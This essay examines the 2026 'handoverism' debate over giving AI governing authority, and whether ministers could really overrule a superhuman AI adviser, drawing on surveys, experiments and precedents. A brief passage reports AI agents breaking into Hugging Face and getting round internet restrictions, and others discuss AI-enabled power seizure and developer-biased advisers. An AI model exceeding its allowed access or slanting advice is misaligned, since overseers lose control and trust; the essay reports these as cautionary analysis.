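*Against Against Handover*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes two views that critics often merge. Successionists want AI to replace humanity regardless of people's interests, which Alexander rejects. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AI (AI that reliably serves those interests) might protect them best if it were in control. Alexander finds this plausible. He describes the state as a service provider and sees no more reason to exempt legislators from automation than to exempt rubbish collectors.

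Alexander also argues that the middle position would not last. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks that leaders' need for soldiers and workers restrains them, and that AI could end that need. Whoever commanded the military AI could then take power. Even if several officials had to approve each order, they could take power together. He thinks the realistic safeguard is military AI that is committed to democracy, but he already counts that as a handover, because the survival of elected government would depend on the AI's values.

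He then asks why voters should leave lawmaking to corrupt politicians. He imagines a constitutional amendment that lets a perfectly aligned AI run for president. Voters could remove the AI at the next election, but the threat of removal would not influence it because it would have no desires of its own. His argument assumes that people could know the AI was perfectly aligned, and he warns that the whole exercise is speculative.

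Proponents of the claim about lives draw an analogy to self-driving cars, according to Mills (2026) in *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Lechterman gives a philosophical version of the argument in *The Perfect Politician*. If democracy is valuable only because it produces good results, then people would have a moral obligation to hand political decisions to any AI that reliably produced better results. He presents this as a reason to re-examine the case for democracy and does not himself call for AI rule.

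The analogy with self-driving cars suits decisions that governments make often and whose results everyone can see. Self-driving cars cover millions of miles, and people largely agree on what counts as a crash. A city could collect similar evidence within a few years by letting AI choose which restaurants to inspect. A finance ministry doesn't have that many comparable cases when it decides on bank guarantees. The argument is therefore a good reason to hand over routine choices with an agreed goal, but a much weaker reason to hand over the decisions that parties fight elections about.

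### The argument for keeping decisions that people make worse

Lechterman considers two replies from philosophers who think democracy is valuable apart from its results. The first is that democracy treats citizens as equals, whereas other systems rank some people above others. He doubts that this would rule out government by AI, since an AI ruler would not be a privileged class living among its subjects. The second is that people have an interest in making their own laws, so even good policies would leave citizens alienated if the policies did not come from their own agency. Lechterman thinks the second reply better explains what people would lose under AI rule, but he is unsure how strong it is, because many people might accept some alienation in return for a large reduction in injustice.

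The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) makes a more practical objection in *Handing over humanity*, an essay of 11 November. She describes moving to San Francisco and hearing an employee of a large AI company say that he saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI once superintelligence arrived. He did not prefer this outcome, but he feared extinction more. Teslo asks where most of humanity would consent to such a regime, what democracy would mean under it, and how anyone could verify that the AI was benevolent. Her evidence comes largely from conversations, and she acknowledges that people who build a technology often predict its effects badly. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30–40% of people working on AI safety support a handover, which is based on her impression rather than a poll.

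Others who want people to keep control doubt they could do so alongside a vastly more capable AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, on the ground that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding. The company would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and would first ask whether people can still monitor the model. For the finance ministry, this would mean keeping the capability gap small instead of learning to govern despite a large one. But perplexity does not measure whether a minister can follow a bank forecast, and a limit low enough to ensure the minister can follow it might also rule out the superhuman advice.

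Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks competition would wear down the middle position. In an October lecture at Harvard he attacked what he called the "silent consensus" that AI will end up running companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay Ball adapted from the lecture and labelled as his own views, argues that if human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them, and competitors then have to do the same. Ball hopes people can prevent this, and pointed out in the lecture that AI has so far displaced fewer workers than believers in the consensus would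 have expected.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that every alternative to a handover to AI that he has seen is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI.

### What people said in November 2026, and what others reported about them

The argument was already public by 25 November, when Axios published Mills's article about Anthropic. Its central claim, attributed to unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, was that a consensus had developed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reported that some people saw this as the worldview of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and quoted his public remarks. In February Amodei had said that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but he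 had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control of AI and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. The reply answered the claim about Amodei but did not address whether some employees hold the view. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

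Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called the idea that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" absurd, and said that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea". Advocates of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but wrote that even if it were true, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". The phrase about free will appeared in the Axios headline, but the article's main claim was about "some decision-making power", so his post and the article contradict each other less than they seem to.

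Two rivals had already spoken publicly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in November that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at the DealBook Summit he too called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as adding that avoiding a handover would probably require the whole industry to act differently. Mills noted that the critics had not named Anthropic, so her view that they meant Amodei is an interpretation. Amodei accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

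Commentators disagreed about how far to believe him. Mowshowitz found that the post matched Amodei's public record, but wondered what democratic control would mean in practice. Williams thinks one can reasonably infer from Amodei's essays that he supports a handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects instead that no public ever voted to build a technology meant to replace human labour, and that a democratic process would have started with that question.

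### Whether an adviser nobody overrules is governing

In his post, Amodei distinguishes governing from automating tasks. He opposes letting AI run the world but has mixed views on letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software without help. He thinks such automation will save many lives, but he would limit it where it threatens jobs or where AI builds its own successors. He also thinks AI can help citizens find common ground while people keep making the political decisions. He is defending a middle position, and advice is the difficult case for his distinction between governing and automating tasks.

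Legally, the finance minister's adviser has no power to govern. It writes recommendations, and she decides. But suppose she always follows them. She would have refused the guarantee if the adviser had recommended refusing it, and she would still have signed if she had privately disagreed with the advice to sign. The decision depends on the adviser's judgement and not on hers, which is what people usually mean when they say that somebody is really in charge.

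A leader's aims may still matter even if she cannot evaluate the advice. A passenger in a self-driving taxi does not steer, but she chooses the destination, and nobody would say that the taxi governs her. Similarly, an AI adviser is carrying out a task rather than governing if its recommendations change when elected people change their goals. An auditor could test this by asking the adviser to redo last year's 40 recommendations with the opposition's priorities in place of the government's. If 15 came out differently, an election would have made a difference to those 15. If none did, either the parties' aims lead to the same policies or the adviser is ignoring those aims.

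The taxi comparison fails when a leader's goal does not determine how to reach it. A passenger going to the station does not usually care which streets the taxi takes, but a minister who asks for a stable banking system does care whether taxpayers or depositors pay for it, and she may not have told the adviser. Each choice the adviser then makes for her is a small act of government, even though no single recommendation looks like one.

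The US government has faced a similar problem with contractors. Federal rules forbid them to perform "inherently governmental" functions, such as setting foreign policy. In 2011, guidance from the White House budget office extended this to contractors who only prepare decisions, if their work is so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it leaves officials no real decision to make. Under this test, an AI adviser whose advice officials always follow would fall on the governing side of Amodei's line, even if officials sign the decisions. The same adviser could also cross the line in one ministry and not in another, depending on how officials used it.

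### Lists of decisions reserved for people

One proposal is to write down which decisions people must make themselves. Governments have already done this for some decisions. Since 2017, German law has allowed an authority to fully automate an administrative decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A computer can therefore apply a fixed rule but not choose between two lawful outcomes. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

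A list of decisions reserved for ministers might include going to war, raising taxes, declaring an emergency and guaranteeing a bank's deposits. Decisions with the highest stakes tend to be rare, so there would be the least evidence that AI makes them better. That is a reason to reserve them, even though they are also the decisions where a worse choice does the most harm.

A list of decisions reserved for people is easy to enforce, since MPs can ask who signed, but it ensures only that a person signs. A stricter rule would require officials to write down a provisional view, with reasons, before they see the AI adviser's recommendation. The committee would then know when the adviser had changed their minds. This would take time that a ministry may not have on the weekend of a bank failure, and officials who expected the adviser to contradict them might write something vague. They might also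 not feel able to keep to their own view.

### Leaving the values to people

Another proposal is to limit AI to forecasts and let people decide what matters. The economist Robin Hanson suggested an early version in 2000, which he summarised as voting on values but betting on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would predict which policies would raise it. An AI adviser could replace the markets.

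In the bank example, the adviser would forecast the effects of each option without recommending one. Suppose it forecasts that a guarantee would cost taxpayers €2 billion on average and that a refusal would cost bank customers €5 billion. The guarantee is worthwhile if the minister thinks a euro lost by a customer matters at least 40% as much as a euro lost by a taxpayer. She can decide how much weight to give customers' losses without understanding the forecast. She can also defend that choice to the committee, and voters can vote against her because of it.

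But someone had to decide whose losses to include. If the adviser counted only households and left out companies with large balances, the figure for customers might be €1.5 billion instead of €5 billion. The minister would then have to value a household's euro a third more than a taxpayer's to justify signing. Whoever drew up the list of losses would have made part of her decision for her, though the figure she received would look like a fact.

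Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s. Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more proof that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The proposal asks the AI adviser to do the same.

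Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that researchers already make value judgements when they classify unclear evidence. She gave the example of a study of the chemical dioxin, in which experts disagreed about how many tumours appeared on the same slides of rat livers. Forecasting a bank panic involves similar choices. In 2007 customers queued to withdraw money from the British bank Northern Rock, and the government guaranteed its deposits within days. A forecaster has to decide whether to classify this as a panic that the guarantee stopped or as the failure of one badly run bank, and that choice affects the probability given to the minister.

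The proposal can still help. Officials could ask for the forecast under several definitions of a panic, and the minister could see whether her decision changed. But with a superhuman adviser, they could examine only a few of the choices behind a forecast, and they would probably need the adviser to tell them which ones mattered. Some forecasts would also leave her little to weigh. If the adviser gave a 95% chance that refusing would bring down five more banks, most ministers could decide without a recommendation.

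### Lafont's argument against shortcuts

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that reforms should not bypass citizens' judgement to get better policies. She criticises several kinds of shortcut, including rule by experts and giving binding power to small groups of citizens chosen by lottery. Either might produce better decisions, but both require everyone else to defer blindly to people whose decisions they cannot control. She thinks citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they live under as reasonable and can demand better reasons when they do not.

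Lafont also doubts that shortcuts deliver the results they promise. A policy usually needs people's cooperation, so a government that bypasses their opinions will achieve less than it expects. This is a good point about vaccination, where an excellent plan fails if people refuse the vaccine, but it is weaker for the bank. A deposit guarantee works only if depositors trust the state to pay, but they don't have to agree that it should.

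Lafont's argument allows for experts and delegation, because citizens can defer to an official without doing so blindly if they have ways to scrutinise and contest what the official does. It counts most strongly against a government that adopts an AI adviser's recommendations and tells the public that the adviser knows best. A government could still use AI to widen public debate, for example by having the adviser set out the best case for each option before parliament votes. MPs would still be unable to check the forecasts behind each case, but they and the voters would be debating the choice, which is what Lafont wants to protect. There would be no time for such a debate if a bank had to be rescued over a single weekend.

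### Public support for AI in office

Opinion surveys suggest that quite a few people would let AI make political decisions. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China. The question asked about cutting the number of MPs and giving their seats to an algorithm, so some respondents may mainly have liked the idea of fewer MPs. The survey covered about 2,800 people in 11 countries, and roughly 250 per country is too few for precise national figures. In a 2019 survey by the same university, about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The different wording could explain much of the gap.

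Both surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the arguments of 2026. Williams says a handover is extremely unpopular with the public, and Castro reports broad support for more oversight of AI in recent American polling. These findings do not show that opinion has reversed, because someone could consistently want more oversight of AI companies and fewer politicians.

Voters have had few chances to choose an AI candidate. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", promising to let an AI system gather residents' views and guide his votes in parliament. He received 179 votes, though independents with little campaign behind them usually do badly. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went further without asking voters, presenting an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025. The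 president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up Diella and for how it worked, so parliament still had a person to question.

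## Would officials have a real choice about following the advice?

Questioning a minister about a decision makes most sense if she could have decided differently. Formally she always could, because an AI adviser only makes recommendations. But three arguments suggest that she would seldom be able to overrule it in practice. The first is that it would be foolish to overrule an adviser with a much better record than her own. The second is that voters would forgive a minister who followed the adviser into a mistake, but punish one who made a mistake by overruling it. The third is that governments, parties and companies that insisted on their own judgement would lose to rivals that deferred to AI.

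### When it makes sense to overrule a better adviser

The rational argument rests on the earlier figures, in which the adviser is right 90% of the time, the minister 60%, and the adviser is right in about 86% of their disagreements. A minister who knows only these figures should never overrule the adviser.

The conclusion holds even if the mistakes aren't independent. Out of every 100 decisions, the adviser gets 30 more right than the minister. That whole difference must come from decisions on which they disagree, because when they agree they are both right or both wrong.

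| How their mistakes overlap | Disagreements in 100 decisions | Adviser right | Minister right | Adviser's success rate when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister also makes every mistake the adviser makes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Their mistakes are independent | 42 | 36 | 6 | 86% |
| The minister makes none of the adviser's mistakes | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |

So even a minister who was right every time the adviser was wrong would do badly if she trusted herself whenever they disagreed. Their agreement is less reassuring if they share mistakes, as it is between two similar advisers. When they agree, they have a 93% chance of being right if their mistakes are independent, but 86% if the minister makes all of the adviser's mistakes. A minister whose officials write her briefings with similar AI systems may be closer to the second case than she realises.

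Overruling the adviser makes sense only if she can tell which decisions are the exceptions. Suppose that in five of every 100 decisions she knows something important that the adviser does not, such as the foreign bank's confidential offer to buy the failing one. In those five she is right 95% of the time and the adviser 50%. If she trusts her own judgement only in those cases, she raises the number of right decisions from 90 to about 92. But if she also trusts it in 15 other decisions, because she wrongly thinks she knows better, and is right in 60% of those, the total falls to about 87. She does better than by always deferring only if she makes fewer than about seven such misjudgements for every five cases of real insight.

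In many cases, an official who has information her AI adviser lacks could share it and ask again. She will be able to do this more often as governments give AI systems secure access to confidential material, so she will have fewer reasons to make exceptions to the advice.

The minister has another reason to overrule the adviser if it is biased towards its developer. Suppose ten of every 100 decisions affect the developer's profits, and in those the adviser always recommends whatever suits the developer, which is the right choice half the time. If it is right in 85 of the other 90, it is still right 90% of the time overall. By using her own judgement on those ten decisions, the minister would get only one more of them right, but that one could matter a great deal if the ten include every large bank rescue. To identify the ten, she would need to know what the developer owns, but she would not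 need expertise in banking.

Political slant is harder to identify. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI system that gives politically tilted advice to individuals. In the model, better-informed people receive less tilted advice, which suggests that a minister who knows far less than her adviser is more exposed to slant. The paper also shows that varying the preferences and beliefs a user states can reveal how far the advice responds to the facts. Officials could try this by asking the adviser the same question several times while claiming different politics and expectations about the bank.

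Philosophers have their own version of the rational argument. Lange uses the term AI preemptionism for the view that a reliable system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. Its main support is the track-record argument, which he traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority reliably outperforms you, anything short of adopting its verdict, such as weighing it against your own evidence, risks making you less accurate.

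Lange objects that an AI system may have missed something the user knows, and that its good record encourages the user to assume it has not. Human experts often hesitate when they are out of their depth, whereas an AI system may sound just as sure as usual. On his alternative, the user defers by default but withholds deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
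- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system probably did not consider.

The bank guarantee meets the first condition, because an adviser with hardly any track record on bank panics has not had its forecasts about them properly tested. Lange therefore gives the minister good reason to hesitate, and he thinks few current AI systems have earned default deference, although some closely tested medical imaging tools come near it. But on a routine question where none of the four conditions applies, under his account she should defer, as she should under preemptionism. The rational argument is therefore strong for a proven adviser on familiar questions but weak for rare decisions. It also assumes that the minister and the adviser agree on what makes one option better than another. If the adviser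 values taxpayers' money less than she does, its 90% record measures success at goals that differ from hers.

### How officials respond to advice in experiments

People often depart from what the rational argument recommends. They may follow an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias) or reject one even when it is more reliable than the alternative (algorithm aversion).

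The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on this in 2023, all carried out in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made it, others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people found the same. In the second experiment, participants were also more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

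Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

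*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related pattern among Dutch police officers, who tried a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers who behave like this still have a choice and can correct a faulty system, but they will also ignore a sound system that contradicts their prejudices.

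*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment from May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets identified a target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The paper compares them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets were less likely to misjudge the advice, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what it deserved.

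Kahn and colleagues think military training and classes on AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and no lives depended on their answers. In real operations, rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

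People seem less prone to automation bias when they are motivated and familiar with the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing the kind of work they normally do. This is encouraging for officials, at least while they have the expertise to recognise a bad answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

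These findings may be poor guides to advice that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Habit could make this worse. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that AI tools that give people direct answers instead of helping them to think were associated with greater reliance over time. When the tools later gave wrong answers, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. A minister who starts out able to overrule her adviser could lose that ability through years of good advice.

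No published experiment appears to have tested elected politicians in this way. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, which investigated Germany and Switzerland, found politicians harder to study than government officials. It focused on officials partly because transparency laws often make information about them easier to obtain. Politicians may behave differently from cadets or police officers, since they are used to hearing confident advice from people with an agenda and their jobs depend on how voters see their decisions.

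### Whether voters punish leaders who overrule the adviser

The legal scholar Harry Surden has described how the electoral argument would work for a judge. An algorithm gives a defendant a high risk score, the judge releases him anyway, and he commits another crime. The record contains a precise number that the judge chose to ignore. If she had followed the score, she could have cited it in her defence.

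Some evidence suggests that judges do think this way. In Kentucky, where voters elect judges, the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect less of the blame if they follow the recommendation and things go wrong. But Kentucky's judges did not feel bound by the algorithm. In 2011, the state began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment before setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases there and found that judges' practice changed significantly at first, but they gradually went back to their old habits.

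If judges expect voters to blame them less for following an algorithm's advice, they are probably wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024) with two representative samples of Americans (923 and 1,842 people). Every participant read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others she agreed or disagreed with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants then rated how much she was to blame.

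Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 9% more than one who decided alone, and a judge who overruled it about 6% more. These differences are small and did not appear in a further sample. Neither choice affected how likely participants were to say they would vote for the judge. On this evidence, following the advice does not protect a leader.

But the same research suggests how the electoral argument could become true. Overruling the algorithm tended to increase blame of the judge among people who trusted experts and reduce it among people who distrusted them. Most participants did not trust experts enough for overruling to increase their blame. If AI advisers built up an excellent public record, more voters might trust them enough to blame officials for overruling them. However, some participants blamed the judge for following the algorithm because they thought she had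 given up her own judgement, and that reaction would reduce the electoral pressure to follow AI advice.

Voters could put pressure on leaders to follow the advice even if they punished every failure equally. On the 90% and 60% figures, a minister who overruled the adviser would be wrong in about 86% of their disagreements, compared with 14% if she complied, so she would be in trouble about six times as often. This assumes that voters can recognise a failure, which is often difficult. Officials can also feel pressure from people other than voters. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told The New Yorker that he would be unlikely to go against an AI assessment that a pupil might be suicidal, because he could be liable.

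Using AI may also affect how people see a government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in Britain about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some read about officials doing the work, and others read about AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. Trust in government averaged 3.71 on a seven-point scale in the second group, compared with 3.21 in the first. But the second group also felt more strongly that the country was losing control over important government decisions.

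Other participants read about the benefits along with a drawback, either that the government might become dependent on AI, that its decisions might be hard to challenge, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them. Trust fell below the level for human officials, and the average score for losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because efficiency wins support at first and wider use then draws attention to the drawbacks. They asked about administration, so their results are only a hint about a prime minister who takes policy advice from AI, though an adviser whom nobody can check would have the same drawbacks.

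People may form their views of AI in government more from public argument than from personal experience. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Working under the AI boss had little effect on their views about AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology could change those views significantly. A minister's political risk might therefore depend on whether newspapers present her as careful for consulting an AI adviser or weak for obeying it.

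Some evidence suggests that people are more willing to give AI a minor share in political decisions than to let it govern. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. By contrast, in the Tokyo suburb of Tama, a candidate who promised to govern as an "AI mayor" won about 4,000 votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) warn in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that officials who use algorithms might face serious public resistance, even though algorithms generally outperform people. If that is right, a minister who overruled her AI adviser might even gain some votes.

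### Leaders who defied the experts and stayed in office

Leaders have long rejected expert consensus, often without losing their jobs over it. In March 2018 the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether new American tariffs on steel and aluminium would make Americans better off, and none agreed. Donald Trump imposed the tariffs anyway. He lost the 2020 election, held during a pandemic, and won in 2024 after promising much wider tariffs.

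Turkey is a starker case because the failure was easy to see. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan insisted that high interest rates cause inflation, the reverse of what most economists think, and from 2021 the central bank cut rates while prices rose. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Voters re-elected Erdoğan in May 2023, and he then appointed a finance minister who supported raising rates. Because his government influences the media, the election was not an entirely fair test of what voters will forgive.

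Herbert Hoover signed the Smoot–Hawley tariff in 1930 after more than 1,000 economists had asked him to veto it. He lost the 1932 election heavily, but that was during the Depression, which had many causes besides the tariff.

These cases count against the electoral argument. Most voters could not judge the economists' reasoning, just as they could not judge a superhuman adviser's, and many supported the leader anyway. Some liked his aims, such as protecting steelworkers, whatever the cost to everyone else. Leaders could also usually find an economist who agreed with them.

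Economists' forecasts are often wrong, and their critics can point to the failures. Defying an AI adviser with a much better public record would be more embarrassing. But if the government kept the adviser's recommendations secret, a leader could defy them without political damage.

### How much choice competition would leave

The competition argument applies whatever any one official thinks or fears. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which maintain strict human oversight will fall behind those that let AI make faster and better decisions about investment and supply. AI systems can also be copied cheaply and work without rest, while the people they replace need years of training. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that firms stop training people in skills they expect AI to take over, which then makes the handover necessary. A finance ministry that stopped recruiting bank analysts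 because its AI adviser was better would eventually have nobody who could disagree with the AI.

States face similar pressures. Countries that rely on people for defence or economic planning may lose ground to countries that rely on AI. Governments also have their own reasons to prefer AI, which can carry out policies consistently and, if they control it successfully, does not take bribes or build a rival centre of power. The same logic could apply to political parties, though Kulveit and colleagues focus on companies and states. A party that let an AI adviser write its programme might beat one whose members wrote theirs, and the losing party would then have a reason to do the same.

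Military targeting is the clearest example so far. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps used an AI-assisted system called Maven to identify targets with 20 people, about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had done in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders can still reject a target, but 20 people have far less time to question each one than 2,000 did, and slowing down puts them at a disadvantage if the enemy is equally fast.

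The bank guarantee is different because the minister has until Sunday night, and no rival finance ministry gains an advantage if she spends an extra hour on the decision. Competition could push her government to acquire an AI adviser, but it would put much less pressure on her to follow a particular recommendation. That pressure might grow over many decisions if the countries that overruled their advisers most often had more bank failures and weaker growth, since investors would notice even if voters did not.

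Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits the argument that competition leaves little room for choice. In February it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors.

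OpenAI then paused, under much the same competitive pressure. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that, after another agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

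The two companies' conduct is consistent if competition makes it hard to promise restraint in advance but does not prevent restraint once something has visibly gone wrong. A government in the same position might suspend its AI adviser after a scandal but be unwilling to overrule it in ordinary circumstances. The comparison is indirect, since pausing work on one's own product is different from rejecting advice. OpenAI was also among the leaders, and a weaker company might have felt unable to stop.

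### What the rate of overruling could show

Records of how often officials overrule an adviser, and what happens afterwards, would test all three arguments better than surveys do. A low rate of overruling would not by itself show that officials lack a real choice, because they might agree with most of the advice. If officials recorded a provisional view before seeing the advice, as under the stricter rule for reserved decisions, researchers could count the disagreements and see whose view prevailed.

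Researchers could then check how the overruled recommendations turned out. If the adviser is right in 86% of disagreements, officials who overrule it without any special insight should be right about 14% of the time, or roughly three times in 20. If they were right ten times in 20, this would be very unlikely to be chance, and would show that they could recognise when the adviser was wrong. If they were right three times in 20, this would support the argument that following the adviser is rational, and a committee would have good reason to ask why they kept overruling it.

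The three arguments also predict different patterns. If the rational argument explains deference, officials should overrule the adviser less often as its record improves, whether or not the public will see its recommendations. If fear of voters explains deference, officials should overrule the adviser less often when its recommendation will be published. A government could test this by choosing at random which routine recommendations to publish. If competition explains deference, overruling should become rare first in defence and trade, where rivals can exploit a slow or poor decision, and last in areas such as pensions.

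To test the electoral argument directly, researchers would check whether officials who overruled the adviser and failed lost their jobs more often than those who followed it and failed. Courts are the best place to start, since they already record the algorithm's recommendation and the judge's decision in thousands of cases. Ministers decide far less often. A finance minister who made 40 such decisions a year would disagree with her adviser on about 17 of them. If she overruled it on four of those, researchers would need five years to collect 20 cases, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

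## Iraq: how leaders answered for acting on intelligence others could not check

No government has published a record of how often its leaders overrule an AI adviser or how they explain doing so. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is a precedent with human advisers. George W. Bush, Tony Blair and John Howard, who led the United States, Britain and Australia, justified the war largely by saying that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. They relied on intelligence that voters could not see and few legislators studied. The central claims were false, and all three leaders faced an election within 26 months of the invasion.

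### What the agencies claimed and how they knew

American intelligence agencies set out their joint view of a question, and where they disagree, in a National Intelligence Estimate. They had not yet written one on Iraq's weapons when four Democratic senators asked for it in September 2002. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), these estimates usually take three to six months. The agencies finished this one in under three weeks and skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

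The American agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Their belief that the biological programme had grown since 1991 depended mainly on reports of mobile laboratories. Most of those reports came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German officials questioned him and passed on his account, but the American agencies had no direct access to him. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the account up.

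The evidence for chemical weapons was little stronger. The agencies estimated that Iraq had up to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the past year. They based this largely on signs that Iraq had moved chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, which they inferred largely from the presence of a particular tanker truck. The committee called this "layering", and complained that analysts did not carry the doubts about one judgement forward to the next. If each of the three judgements had a 70% chance of being right, assuming the one before it was right, the chance that all three were right would be only 34%.

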